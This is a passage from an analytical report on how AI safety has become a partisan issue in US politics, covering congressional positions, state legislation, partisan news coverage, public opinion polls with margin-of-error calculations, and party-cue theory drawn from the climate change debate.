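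The study gives stronger evidence that speculation dominated those hearings than that concern about extinction causes legislators to neglect other harms. It mainly criticizes the industry's promises, and a legislator can distrust those promises while still taking a warning seriously. The hearings also took place before labs disclosed the incidents of 2026, which gave Congress actual conduct to examine.

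Democrats are also divided. Axios reports that Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a centrist, ordered a one-year pause on new data centers, while Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator, had wanted three years. A White House official responded to both positions by accusing Democrats of wanting to "stifle innovation" and weaken the country's position against China. In Congress, some Democrats share Republicans' worry about China, and many candidates need campaign money that the AI industry can provide.

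The parties share a few of these concerns. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, hopes to work with libertarian Republicans on surveillance. Republicans in Pennsylvania and West Virginia have joined Democrats there on bills to restrict the misuse of personal data. Both parties are also concerned about child protection and jobs.

### How far apart members of Congress are

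The NOTUS database is the most direct attempt to count these positions. Its author, Anusha Mathur, classed nearly 70% of Republicans as positive toward AI and nearly 60% of Democrats as critical. She emailed every member to check her classifications, and ten agreed to interviews while 38 others sent statements.

The replies lowered the share of Democrats counted as critical. Representative Dave Min of California had warned at a roundtable that the problems AI creates could lead to "a revolution". After Mathur contacted him, he sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" and mentioned its dangers, and she moved him from "critical" to "mixed". Without about a dozen such changes, the share of critical Democrats would have been about nine points higher, close to the share of positive Republicans. The only Republican office that asked for a change wanted its member to count as more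 positive.

The Democrats may have had mixed views all along, or they may have wanted to avoid offending donors and employers. The database can't distinguish between these explanations. It also leaves out more than half of Congress. Those members may be less divided, since members with strong opinions are more likely to have made a statement that Mathur could find.

Which party was in power may also explain some of the gap. Chueri and Törnberg used language models to search about 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for passages on AI and work. After they accounted for party family, country and year, governing parties were more likely to present AI as an opportunity, and opposition parties were more likely to present it as a threat. If American politicians behave similarly, some Democrats may become less critical of AI when their party next holds the presidency,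 and some Republicans may become more critical.

Ideology still mattered in those parliaments. Radical-left parties mostly called for regulation and restriction, while conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties mostly wanted to encourage adoption. So did the radical right, even though workers threatened by automation often vote for it. Hawley and Bannon therefore depart from the usual position of right-wing populists abroad. But the study covers speeches about work, which made up less than 1% of all speeches even in 2026, and a party could support AI in offices while wanting strict tests for frontier models.

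### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture occurs when a company gains control over the rules that govern it and uses them to its advantage, often at the expense of smaller rivals. Sacks also said Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

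Sacks treated a statement about the dangers of AI as a business tactic. He was answering Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Clark had shared an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, in which he described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

Sacks's claim about the states is easier to check than his claim about motives. State legislatures introduced nearly 150 bills on AI between 2019 and 2022 and another 191 in 2023, before frontier safety laws became a major dispute. Many of those bills concerned police, hiring or elections, and Anthropic can't have been the main cause of them. His claim is stronger if he meant only frontier laws, since Anthropic had endorsed California's 2025 law, but legislators and independent advocacy groups had been working on such laws for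 some time.

Anthropic's executives responded by stressing their common ground with the administration. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rebutted the accusation and aligned himself with Vice President Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, a prominent Democratic donor, also defended Anthropic, which may have made it look more partisan to Republicans who already distrusted it.

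This exchange shows party politics affecting how a lab's leaders spoke in public. It isn't evidence that Anthropic changed its tests or its research.

Vlasto, Leading the Future's spokesman, made a similar accusation against Alex Bores, the New York legislator the network had chosen as its first target. He told Weigel that Bores was serving the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find ways to do the most good and often worry about AI catastrophe. Like Sacks, Vlasto focused on who was giving the warning. Bores replied that his opponents were looking for a "boogeyman".

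### What turns an AI bill into a party fight

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied state legislatures before most voters had heard of ChatGPT. They emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied (about 2%). They also examined four AI regulations that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022.

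Most legislators in both parties, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans, considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Overall, 65% of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed about the government's role, with 67% of Democrats preferring formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support giving government more capacity and expertise in AI.

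Democratic and Republican legislators also disagreed about AI in areas where their parties already disagreed. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. Opinions on self-driving cars were nearly identical. These percentages come from roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the large gaps are more reliable than the small ones. Legislators who answer a survey about AI may also know more about it than their colleagues.

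A larger survey found a similar pattern among county, city and township officials. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, questioned 524 of them in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Republicans and Democrats expected similar effects from AI but differed over regulation. After ChatGPT's release, support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16. So greater attention to AI doesn't necessarily widen the gap between the parties.

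Jacobson and colleagues identify four features of a bill that can trigger party loyalties: how its supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which policy subsystem the bill enters. A policy subsystem consists of the officials, interest groups and experts who regularly deal with one area, such as insurance or criminal justice. They usually have established arguments and alliances, which can carry over to a new bill.

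Idaho's House Bill 118 of 2019 concerned pretrial risk assessment, in which software estimates how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. The bill's supporters initially said that the software could be biased against racial minorities. Some legislators denied that such bias existed, and a lawyer representing Idaho's criminal defense attorneys opposed the bill because he thought the existing bail system was more unfair. The bill narrowly passed its committee.

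Its sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, then focused on transparency. He argued that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave each factor, so the public should at least be able to see inside "the black box". Republicans could agree with that description of the problem without accepting a claim about racism.

The original bill would have required proof that the software was free of bias, which legislators weren't sure anyone could provide. The amended bill instead required companies to open their documents to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

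Companies that insure bail supported the bill. They earn less when courts release defendants without bail, so they wanted to restrict software that might replace it. The head of their trade association helped draft the bill and testified for it. This gave the bill business support among Republicans who might have resisted regulation on behalf of business.

Finally, supporters moved the debate away from criminal justice. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The bill began to look like a rule about how government uses software on citizens, and legislators who had opposed it became interested. Both chambers passed it unanimously.

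Jacobson and colleagues call this last move "subsystem shopping", which means presenting an issue as part of whichever policy area offers the best chance of agreement. Supporters change which earlier disputes legislators associate with a bill. This differs from choosing a friendlier court or committee, because the same committee may hear the bill throughout.

To reach that agreement, legislators dropped the requirement that anyone show the software was fair. In Illinois, too, the parties agreed only while the law required little of employers. A 2019 law that made employers tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews passed with support from both parties. When legislators proposed in 2021 that some employers also report applicants' race, a group of Republicans voted against the proposal.

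A demanding law can also win votes from both parties, as one did in Colorado. In 2021, a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed there on a party-line vote after insurers clashed with civil rights and consumer groups over it. A year later, some Republicans voted for a stricter bill that paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported that bill, and only two industry witnesses opposed it. The two bills differed in too many other ways to tell how much the academics mattered.

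All four cases ended in a law, so they offer little evidence about bills that failed because of party conflict, and none of them involved frontier models. Still, a bill requiring frontier models to be tested by outside experts would combine openness about what a system does, which appealed to both parties, with a stronger government role, which divided them. It could also face more organized opposition. Clearview AI, the facial-recognition company that testified in Colorado, had no long history of lobbying, but Jacobson and colleagues report that AI developers have since coordinated their lobbying better. Supporters might win more Republican votes by presenting the tests as a national security measure, but officials could then keep the results secret.

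### How news outlets cover AI risk

Researchers have compared how left-leaning and right-leaning outlets cover AI, though they have measured different things. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, the earliest large American comparison, examined 7,840 articles and found more aversion to AI in liberal-leaning outlets, which the researchers linked to greater concern that AI would magnify social bias. The articles appeared in outlets such as The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal between May 2019 and May 2021, according to Virginia Tech's *How certain media talks about artificial intelligence* (2023), so they predate ChatGPT.

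Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, asked which risks outlets mention. They collected articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort the harms in them into seven categories. Its choices agreed well with those of human readers on a sample. The American part of the study covers 7,893 articles from 69 outlets. These are the shares of articles in the outermost groups that mentioned each of four kinds of risk:

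| Kind of risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets gave AI discrimination more attention than left-leaning ones did, but the two groups focused on different victims. Right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots that learned to favor the left and about an image from Google's Gemini that showed the American founders as people of color. Left-leaning outlets wrote about facial recognition that led police to arrest a pregnant Black woman. Both audiences might therefore like a politician's promise to stop AI discrimination but disagree about what it should cover. Coverage of malicious use was also divided, with right-leaning outlets fearing that the government would use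 AI to remove conservative thought from the internet and left-leaning outlets fearing that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories.

The right-leaning group contained only about 460 articles. The researchers also couldn't collect articles behind paywalls, so their results describe freely available news better than they describe the most prominent newspapers.

The tone of coverage has not clearly become more partisan. *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a master's thesis (Paluch, 2026), used software to score positive and negative language in 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. Tone became slightly more negative over the seven years, at a similar rate in left, center and right outlets. This is compatible with the earlier finding about liberal outlets, because two groups of outlets can start at different levels and still change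 at the same rate.

Outlets differed more in their short-term reactions. Around the release of ChatGPT, tone shifted more positively in left-leaning and centrist outlets than in right-leaning ones. Paluch counted only articles with the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so his sample may miss later stories that used only the word "chatbot" or a product's name.

Neither study measured how outlets cover politicians' decisions on AI, where party loyalty may matter more. AllSides' *Media bias alert two different narratives one shared fear* compared how CNN and Fox News reported executive orders on AI from Presidents Biden and Trump. Each outlet's tone depended on who was president, although AllSides thought the orders had much in common. Two outlets can't establish a national pattern, but the result fits with evidence that governing parties elsewhere tend to be more positive about AI.

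Outlets without a strong partisan purpose tend to be cautious. *Disappointment or hype?*, an analysis of three leading American dailies, found that they focused more on current uses of AI than on speculative futures. Their tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or sellers.

In South Korea, conservative coverage mostly emphasized AI's benefits and its value for development, according to Chang's *Does the Media's Partisanship Influence News Coverage on Artificial Intelligence Issues?* (2024). Her study used two prominent newspapers, according to PsyPost's *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds*. This finding resembles the early American results more than the later ones, in which right-leaning outlets expressed many fears of their own.

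### How "AI safety" came to suggest censorship

Before chatbots became popular, social media companies had "trust and safety" teams, which removed harassment, hate speech and false information. Many conservatives regarded this work as censorship. When AI companies began talking about safety, those conservatives had reason to expect the same from them.

Labs' methods made it hard to separate decisions about acceptable speech from work meant to prevent deaths. Developers use much the same process to teach a chatbot to refuse requests for racist jokes and requests for nerve agent instructions. They collect possible answers, people or software rate the refusals more highly, and training then makes similar answers more likely. A company may describe both results as safety.

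In his 2023 essay, Andreessen argued that rules on chatbots' answers would expand as social media's rules had, to cover more and more opinions. He also observed that people who feared extinction were unhappy to see disputes over hate speech and misinformation take over the discussion of AI risk.

Governments and researchers also combined the subjects. Biden's 2023 executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI included both security standards and protections for citizens and workers. Hatz and colleagues asked local officials about regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair", and 72% thought such regulation would be beneficial. Officials who wanted reliable systems but distrusted government rules on fairness could give only one answer to both.

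The images that Google's Gemini chatbot produced in early 2024 then gave conservatives an easily understood example. Jacobson and colleagues note that Vance told an international meeting in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In the same speech, he promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI, and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

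These statements don't prove that either man confused tests for dangerous abilities with content moderation, since a politician who opposes regulation may find it useful to associate the two. The effect on a lab could be the same either way, because a company that wants to avoid accusations of censorship has a reason to stop using the word "safety", whether or not it changes the work.

Allaham and colleagues found politicized language in news stories about AI misuse and discrimination, but not in stories about failures of AI systems themselves. In covering those failures, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote about human extinction and the loss of control over civilization.

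## How far the American public has divided by party

Most Republicans and most Democrats want the government to regulate AI more, though the majority is larger among Democrats. The two groups disagree more about how fast AI is developing, how much competition with China matters and whether to trust AI companies. Republicans and Democrats distrusted the companies about equally in 2024, but by early 2026 Democrats distrusted them more.

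Pollsters seldom ask about the tests labs run before releasing a model. Most of their questions are about AI or regulation in general, so the results are better evidence of the political climate around the labs than of support for any particular safety practice.

### Who ran the polls

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, has repeated some of its questions about AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports two of its 2025 surveys, and *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) compares responses from 2024 and February 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey about the pace of development by AP-NORC, a joint polling center of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC.

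Several of the polls came from universities. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran a national survey in April 2025. A climate communication center at the University of Southern California's Annenberg school ran one in October 2026 for a podcast on AI and data centers, and published it as *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026).

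News organizations also sponsor polls. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) includes The Economist's regular poll. Public First, a London firm that shares its name with the American campaign network, did the fieldwork for Politico's poll. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives Politico's results by party.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), based in Washington, both conducts polls on AI regulation and advocates for it. Its director, Daniel Colson, described the measures in its January 2025 poll as "core policy asks", according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. The institute's June 2026 poll appears in Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. Even without fabricating results, an advocate can influence how public opinion appears by choosing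 which proposals to ask about and how to describe them.

AIPI's figures are not unusually high, however. In June 2026, it found 68% support for a government review of advanced models. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, though the two questions differ.

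| Subject | Poll | Answer | Rep. | Dem. | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Pew, June 9–15, 2025; 5,023 adults | "More concerned than excited" about AI's increased use in daily life | 50% | 51% | 1 |
| Concern | Economist/YouGov, September 18–21, 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 29% | 53% | 24 |
| Pace | AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026; 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 54% | 76% | 22 |
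| Regulation | AIPI, January 19–21, 2025; 1,228 respondents | Favor safety mandates and government approval before release, when offered several approaches | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Regulation | UMass Amherst, April 2025; national sample | Government should strictly regulate AI | 54% | 66% | 12 |
| Regulation | AIPI, June 10–11, 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Support a "formal review process" before wide release | 64% | 76% | 12 |
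| Regulation | USC Annenberg, October 2026; 2,980 adults | Government does too little to regulate AI | 68% | 86% | 18 |
| Pause | Politico, September 13–15, 2026; 2,064 adults | Pause AI development to reduce risks | 44% | 58% | 14 |
| Trust in government | Pew, March 24–30, 2025; 3,605 adults | Trust the US a lot or some to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 36% | 18 |
| Trust in government | Pew, February 17–23, 2026; adults | Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 61% | 74% | 13 |
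| Trust in companies | Pew, February 17–23, 2026; adults | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 53% | 65% | 12 |

The pollsters also define the parties differently, so a gap of a few points between rows means little. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, while Politico's poll sorted people by their 2024 presidential vote.

### Where the gap has grown

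To measure issue polarization, a pollster has to ask the same question at least twice, because one poll can't show whether the gap between the parties is growing. Pew has repeated its questions about concern over AI, trust in government and trust in companies, and the results show a different pattern for each.

Republicans and Democrats reached similar levels of concern about AI between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. By June 2025, the Republican share had fallen to 50% and the Democratic share had risen to 51%. Because the shares were moving in opposite directions, their similarity doesn't show that the parties had settled on a shared view. If both trends continued, Democrats would soon be clearly more worried than Republicans.

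The Economist/YouGov result of September 2026 fits that prediction: Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. But that question measured how strongly people felt, while Pew asked which of two feelings was stronger. A Republican who was mildly uneasy about AI could count as concerned in Pew's survey and still not call the risks "very serious". Some of the difference between the two gaps therefore comes from wording, and the rest may come from events in the fifteen months between the surveys.

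Democrats have replaced Republicans as the party with less trust in the government to regulate AI. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in its ability to do so. By February 2026, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. The president was a Democrat during the earlier survey and a Republican during the later one, so many respondents may simply have been judging the administration.

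In the USC Annenberg survey, Democrats were also the group most likely to complain that the government does too little, so their distrust of the government doesn't imply opposition to regulation. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, more Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively (54%) than trusted the United States (36%). Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China to regulate AI.

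Trust in companies is the clearest case of issue polarization. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. The national average stayed at 59%, so it doesn't show this change.

Republicans and Democrats have moved further apart in their views of OpenAI, according to the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the country's most visible companies. In 2024, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by May 2026 it was 12 points higher. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Axios suggests that President Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured Republicans. It also points to young people, who lean Democratic and fear that AI will take entry-level jobs.

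Anthropic was the exception, with a score that differed by only one point between the parties. It ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had angered the administration by refusing to remove safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its similar scores across parties suggest that a public quarrel with a Republican president doesn't automatically make a lab look Democratic.

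That is encouraging for a lab that wants to be strict about safety without taking a side, though a reputation score covers much more than safety, and many respondents may not have heard of the quarrel. The poll suggests that Americans are coming to associate the AI industry with a party more than they do AI safety. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, said that Big Tech had looked progressive for a decade and that AI firms other than Anthropic had since shifted to the right.

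### How "bipartisan" and "divided" can both be right

An AP-NORC poll found that 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats think AI is developing too fast. A journalist could accurately report this as agreement between majorities of both parties or as a 22-point gap between them.

Eichen and colleagues had expected a partisan divide over strict regulation. They found 54% support among Republicans and 66% among Democrats, and concluded that the parties were "of one mind". They also found no significant effect of party after adjusting for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. But adjusting for ideology removes part of the difference between the parties, because conservatives are mostly Republicans and liberals are mostly Democrats. The unadjusted figures are more relevant to a Republican legislator, who has to win votes from the Republicans in her district with the views they actually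 hold.

Majorities within parties and gaps between them matter for different political decisions. A senator deciding whether she can safely vote for a testing bill wants to know whether most of her party's voters support it, while a candidate choosing a primary theme wants to know how many of his own voters it would annoy. A promise to slow AI down would please about three-quarters of Democratic supporters but little more than half of Republican supporters. Democratic candidates therefore have more to gain from making that promise, even though majorities in both parties support slowing AI down.

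Republicans and Democrats agree most about what the government should aim for. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Answers on both goals were similar across the two parties. Keeping AI under human control is the goal closest to the labs' work on catastrophic risk.

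Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats were more likely to stress the environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Ipsos' *What Americans agree on about AI* reports agreement on regulation but more division over discrimination and the environment, issues that already divided the parties before AI.

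*AI Governance*, which describes a survey by the nonprofit Fathom, notes that almost everybody agrees when a pollster asks whether child safety or accountability matters. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing, so Fathom asked people to rate principles for a good future with AI, then restated the principles with their downsides, such as verification "even if it slows innovation". Finally, it made people choose between principles that might conflict.

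In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents favored safety standards even though the question mentioned slower development. The other 14% opposed the standards or gave no opinion. If all of them were Republicans, and Republicans made up a third of the sample, about 58% of Republicans would still have supported the standards. The parties could differ considerably on this question, but a majority of Republicans must have said yes.

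Republicans and Democrats also differed little when asked to choose between safety and innovation. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September online poll of 1,007 likely voters, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats put safety first. Only 18% of Republicans chose innovation.

Support for pausing AI development differs by party. In Politico's poll, 58% of the Democratic group wanted a pause and 28% wanted development to continue. The Republican group split almost evenly, 44% for a pause and 40% against. When Quinnipiac offered several options, 30% of Americans chose to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. Polls that offer only a pause or full-speed development therefore omit slowing down, which may be the most popular choice.

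The disagreement over a pause is not mainly about whether AI could be catastrophic. In the same Politico poll, 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a significant or moderate risk, the totals were 61% of the Republican group and 72% of the Democratic group. Many Republicans therefore believe the danger is real but oppose a pause. China is a likely reason, since Goddard reports that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the American lead.

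A rule that requires labs to test their models and submit to outside checks has support in both parties. But Republican voters would divide over a rule that made labs stop while Chinese companies continue, and a lab that opposed such a rule could count on support from many of them.

### How much a 12-point gap can tell

AIPI's June 2026 poll found that 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal review process for the most advanced models. To judge how solid that gap is, suppose that 350 of the poll's 1,007 respondents were Republicans and another 350 were Democrats. A different random sample would have given somewhat different figures, and the margin of error estimates how different. For a gap between two separate groups, the usual formula is:

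margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two parties' shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group, and 1.96 is the multiplier for the usual 95% confidence level. With these figures:

- Republicans contribute 0.64 × 0.36 / 350, or about 0.00066.
- Democrats contribute 0.76 × 0.24 / 350, or about 0.00052.
- The square root of the sum is about 0.034, and multiplying by 1.96 gives about 0.067.

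The margin of error on the gap is therefore about 7 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 19 points. This margin is larger than the one a pollster prints for the whole poll, partly because each party group is smaller than the full sample and partly because the gap combines the uncertainty in both parties' figures.

Even seven points is too small a margin, because pollsters weight their samples. If few young men answer, for example, the pollster counts each of them more than once, so the result depends on fewer people. A simple random sample of 1,007 people would have a margin of about 3.1 points, but the published margin was 4.2. If weighting widened the margin for the gap in the same proportion, that margin would be about 9 points. Democrats would still probably be more supportive than Republicans, but the gap could be anywhere from 3 to 21 points.

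The 22-point gap on pace in the AP-NORC poll is much more reliable. With 700 people in each party and a similar allowance for weighting, its margin of error would be about 7 points.

Sampling error alone could explain why the gap between the parties appears to have grown between two AIPI polls. In January 2025, 74% of both parties favored safety mandates, while in June 2026 the parties were 12 points apart. If the January poll had the same proportions of Republicans and Democrats as the June poll, the margin of error for the change in the gap would be about 9 points before weighting and about 12 after it, which is as large as the apparent change.

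The comparison would be invalid even with very large samples, because AIPI asked different questions each time. In January 2025, it described several approaches to regulation. One required safety measures and approval from a government board before release, and another regulated only users, not developers. A Republican who wanted modest rules might have chosen the strict approach because the alternative was no rules for developers. In June 2026, AIPI asked whether people supported one specific proposal, and the same Republican could say no without opposing all rules for developers.

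The January poll shows how much the gap between the parties depends on a question's wording. Democrats and Republicans gave identical answers on safety mandates, but 63% of Democrats and only 48% of Republicans wanted Congress to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, a gap of 15 points. A pollster who asked the first question one year and the second the next could wrongly report rapid polarization.

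Some respondents may also have answered the June question with Trump's policy in mind. Eight days before the poll began, he had signed an executive order that asked developers to submit their models voluntarily for a government security review. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that survey results on AI depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing, and that the field lacks good surveys that repeat the same questions over the years.

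### Neither party owns the issue

Voters have not decided which party is better on AI. Three polls taken or published in September 2026 had different results. Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party.

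The option to reject both parties may explain part of the disagreement. People who know little about either party's AI policy can pick the party they usually support when they have to choose one. But only about half of party supporters in the AP-NORC poll thought their own party would handle AI better.

Republicans are also less sure about Trump's AI policy than about his presidency as a whole. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and another 42% weren't sure. Among Democrats, 86% disapproved of his handling of AI policy, in line with their view of him as president, and only 10% weren't sure.

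Many Republicans are undecided. Those who learn more about Trump's position may adopt it, as people often do when they hear where their party stands, or they may notice that it conflicts with their own preference. While 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, only 28% thought that Trump did.

### What voters cared about in November

Polls taken after the midterms show continued distrust of the industry. In November 2026, 33% of adults had confidence in technology leaders, lower than for any other group in the survey, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026). WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026) reports that more than 75% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats polled in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey worried about misleading political content made with AI. Such content is a different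 problem from a lab losing control of its model, so this agreement between the parties is weak evidence of support for frontier safety.

The same caution applies to party differences over data centers. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 52% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats opposed building data centers nearby. When asked why, 28% of opponents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographic differences. This is a correlation, and it concerns views on data centers more than views on AI models.

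AI also ranked low among voters' reasons for choosing a candidate. Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal polls for Republicans, said AI came last in the firm's post-election survey, where 1% of voters said it drove their vote. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that respondents nevertheless put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

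Cygnal's 1% is compatible with the exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, because a voter can call five issues major factors and still name the cost of living when asked what decided her vote. Both results fit a public that dislikes the AI industry but rarely votes on that basis. In May, Axios had placed AI "up there with jobs, the economy, immigration and climate change", which looks premature given Cygnal's result.

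Low salience is a problem for the pressure view, which holds that politicians will change their policy because opposing AI safety loses them votes. A Republican senator can vote against a popular testing law at little risk if almost none of his supporters will base their vote on it. But low salience also allows the quiet compromise that Leicht prefers.

Public attitudes differ between countries as well as between parties. Dreksler and colleagues report that people in China and India are often more positive and optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain, although most of the surveys they reviewed came from North America and Europe.

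## What changes the public's associations with AI safety

Many Americans haven't decided which party is better on AI, so their associations with AI safety could still change. Voters may adopt their party leaders' position, find a message's content persuasive, or form new associations with AI after an event such as an accident. Researchers have tested many messages about AI, but they have barely tested the effect of putting a party's name on an AI safety rule.

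### Following party leaders

The political scientist John Zaller set out an influential theory of party cues in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In simplified form, it has four steps:

1. Politicians take positions, and journalists report them.
2. People who follow politics closely notice these messages, while others miss most of them.
3. People who notice a message tend to accept it if it comes from their own party and resist it if it comes from the other.
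4. When a pollster asks for an opinion, people answer from whatever comes to mind, and recent messages come to mind easily.

On this theory, voters divide only after their parties' leaders do. When the leaders agree, the opinions of attentive voters in both parties shift in the same direction. When the leaders disagree, attentive voters' opinions move apart first, and those of people who ignore politics hardly change.

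Political scientists disagree about why people follow party cues. A Republican who knows nothing about testing AI models may assume that politicians who share her other views have judged the matter as she would. If so, she should rely on the cue less as she learns more. Tappin and McKay's finding that information about a policy weakens the cue's effect fits this explanation. But she may instead adopt her party's position out of loyalty and use whatever she learns to defend it, in which case more information would do little to reduce the partisan division.

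Jacobson and colleagues attribute the early agreement between the parties partly to state legislators having few cues to follow when they first took up AI. They also point to the lack of settled coalitions and of an obvious committee or agency to handle the issue. If they are right, the early agreement is weaker evidence that AI safety can stay bipartisan once party leaders take clear positions.

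### What happened with climate change

Climate change is a good test of the theory because pollsters have asked about it for decades. In the fall of 1997, the Clinton administration campaigned for the treaty that became the Kyoto Protocol, while opponents campaigned against it. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after these campaigns. Average opinion changed little, but the views of strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart.

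In 2012, the sociologist Robert Brulle and two colleagues published an analysis of a longer period, using 74 surveys taken between 2002 and 2010. They found that public concern about climate change rose and fell mainly with politicians' statements and votes and with the state of the economy. Scientific information had little effect, and extreme weather had none.

Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula combined nearly 200 polls, the earliest from 1986, with a computer analysis of news coverage. Changes in climate skepticism, even among Republican voters, followed messages from party leaders, especially Democratic leaders. Some Republicans may therefore have become skeptical because Democrats were urging action, as well as because their own leaders told them to doubt climate change. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 people to test whether party leaders' messages affect skepticism.

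This is the best available evidence for the backlash view's claim that one party's support can turn the other party's voters away. It counts against Garrison Lovely's claim that a popular position loses nothing when a partisan politician adopts it. But polls and news coverage can't rule out a common cause. Fossil fuel companies lobbied Republican politicians and paid for advertising aimed at the public, so leaders and voters may both have been responding to the same campaign.

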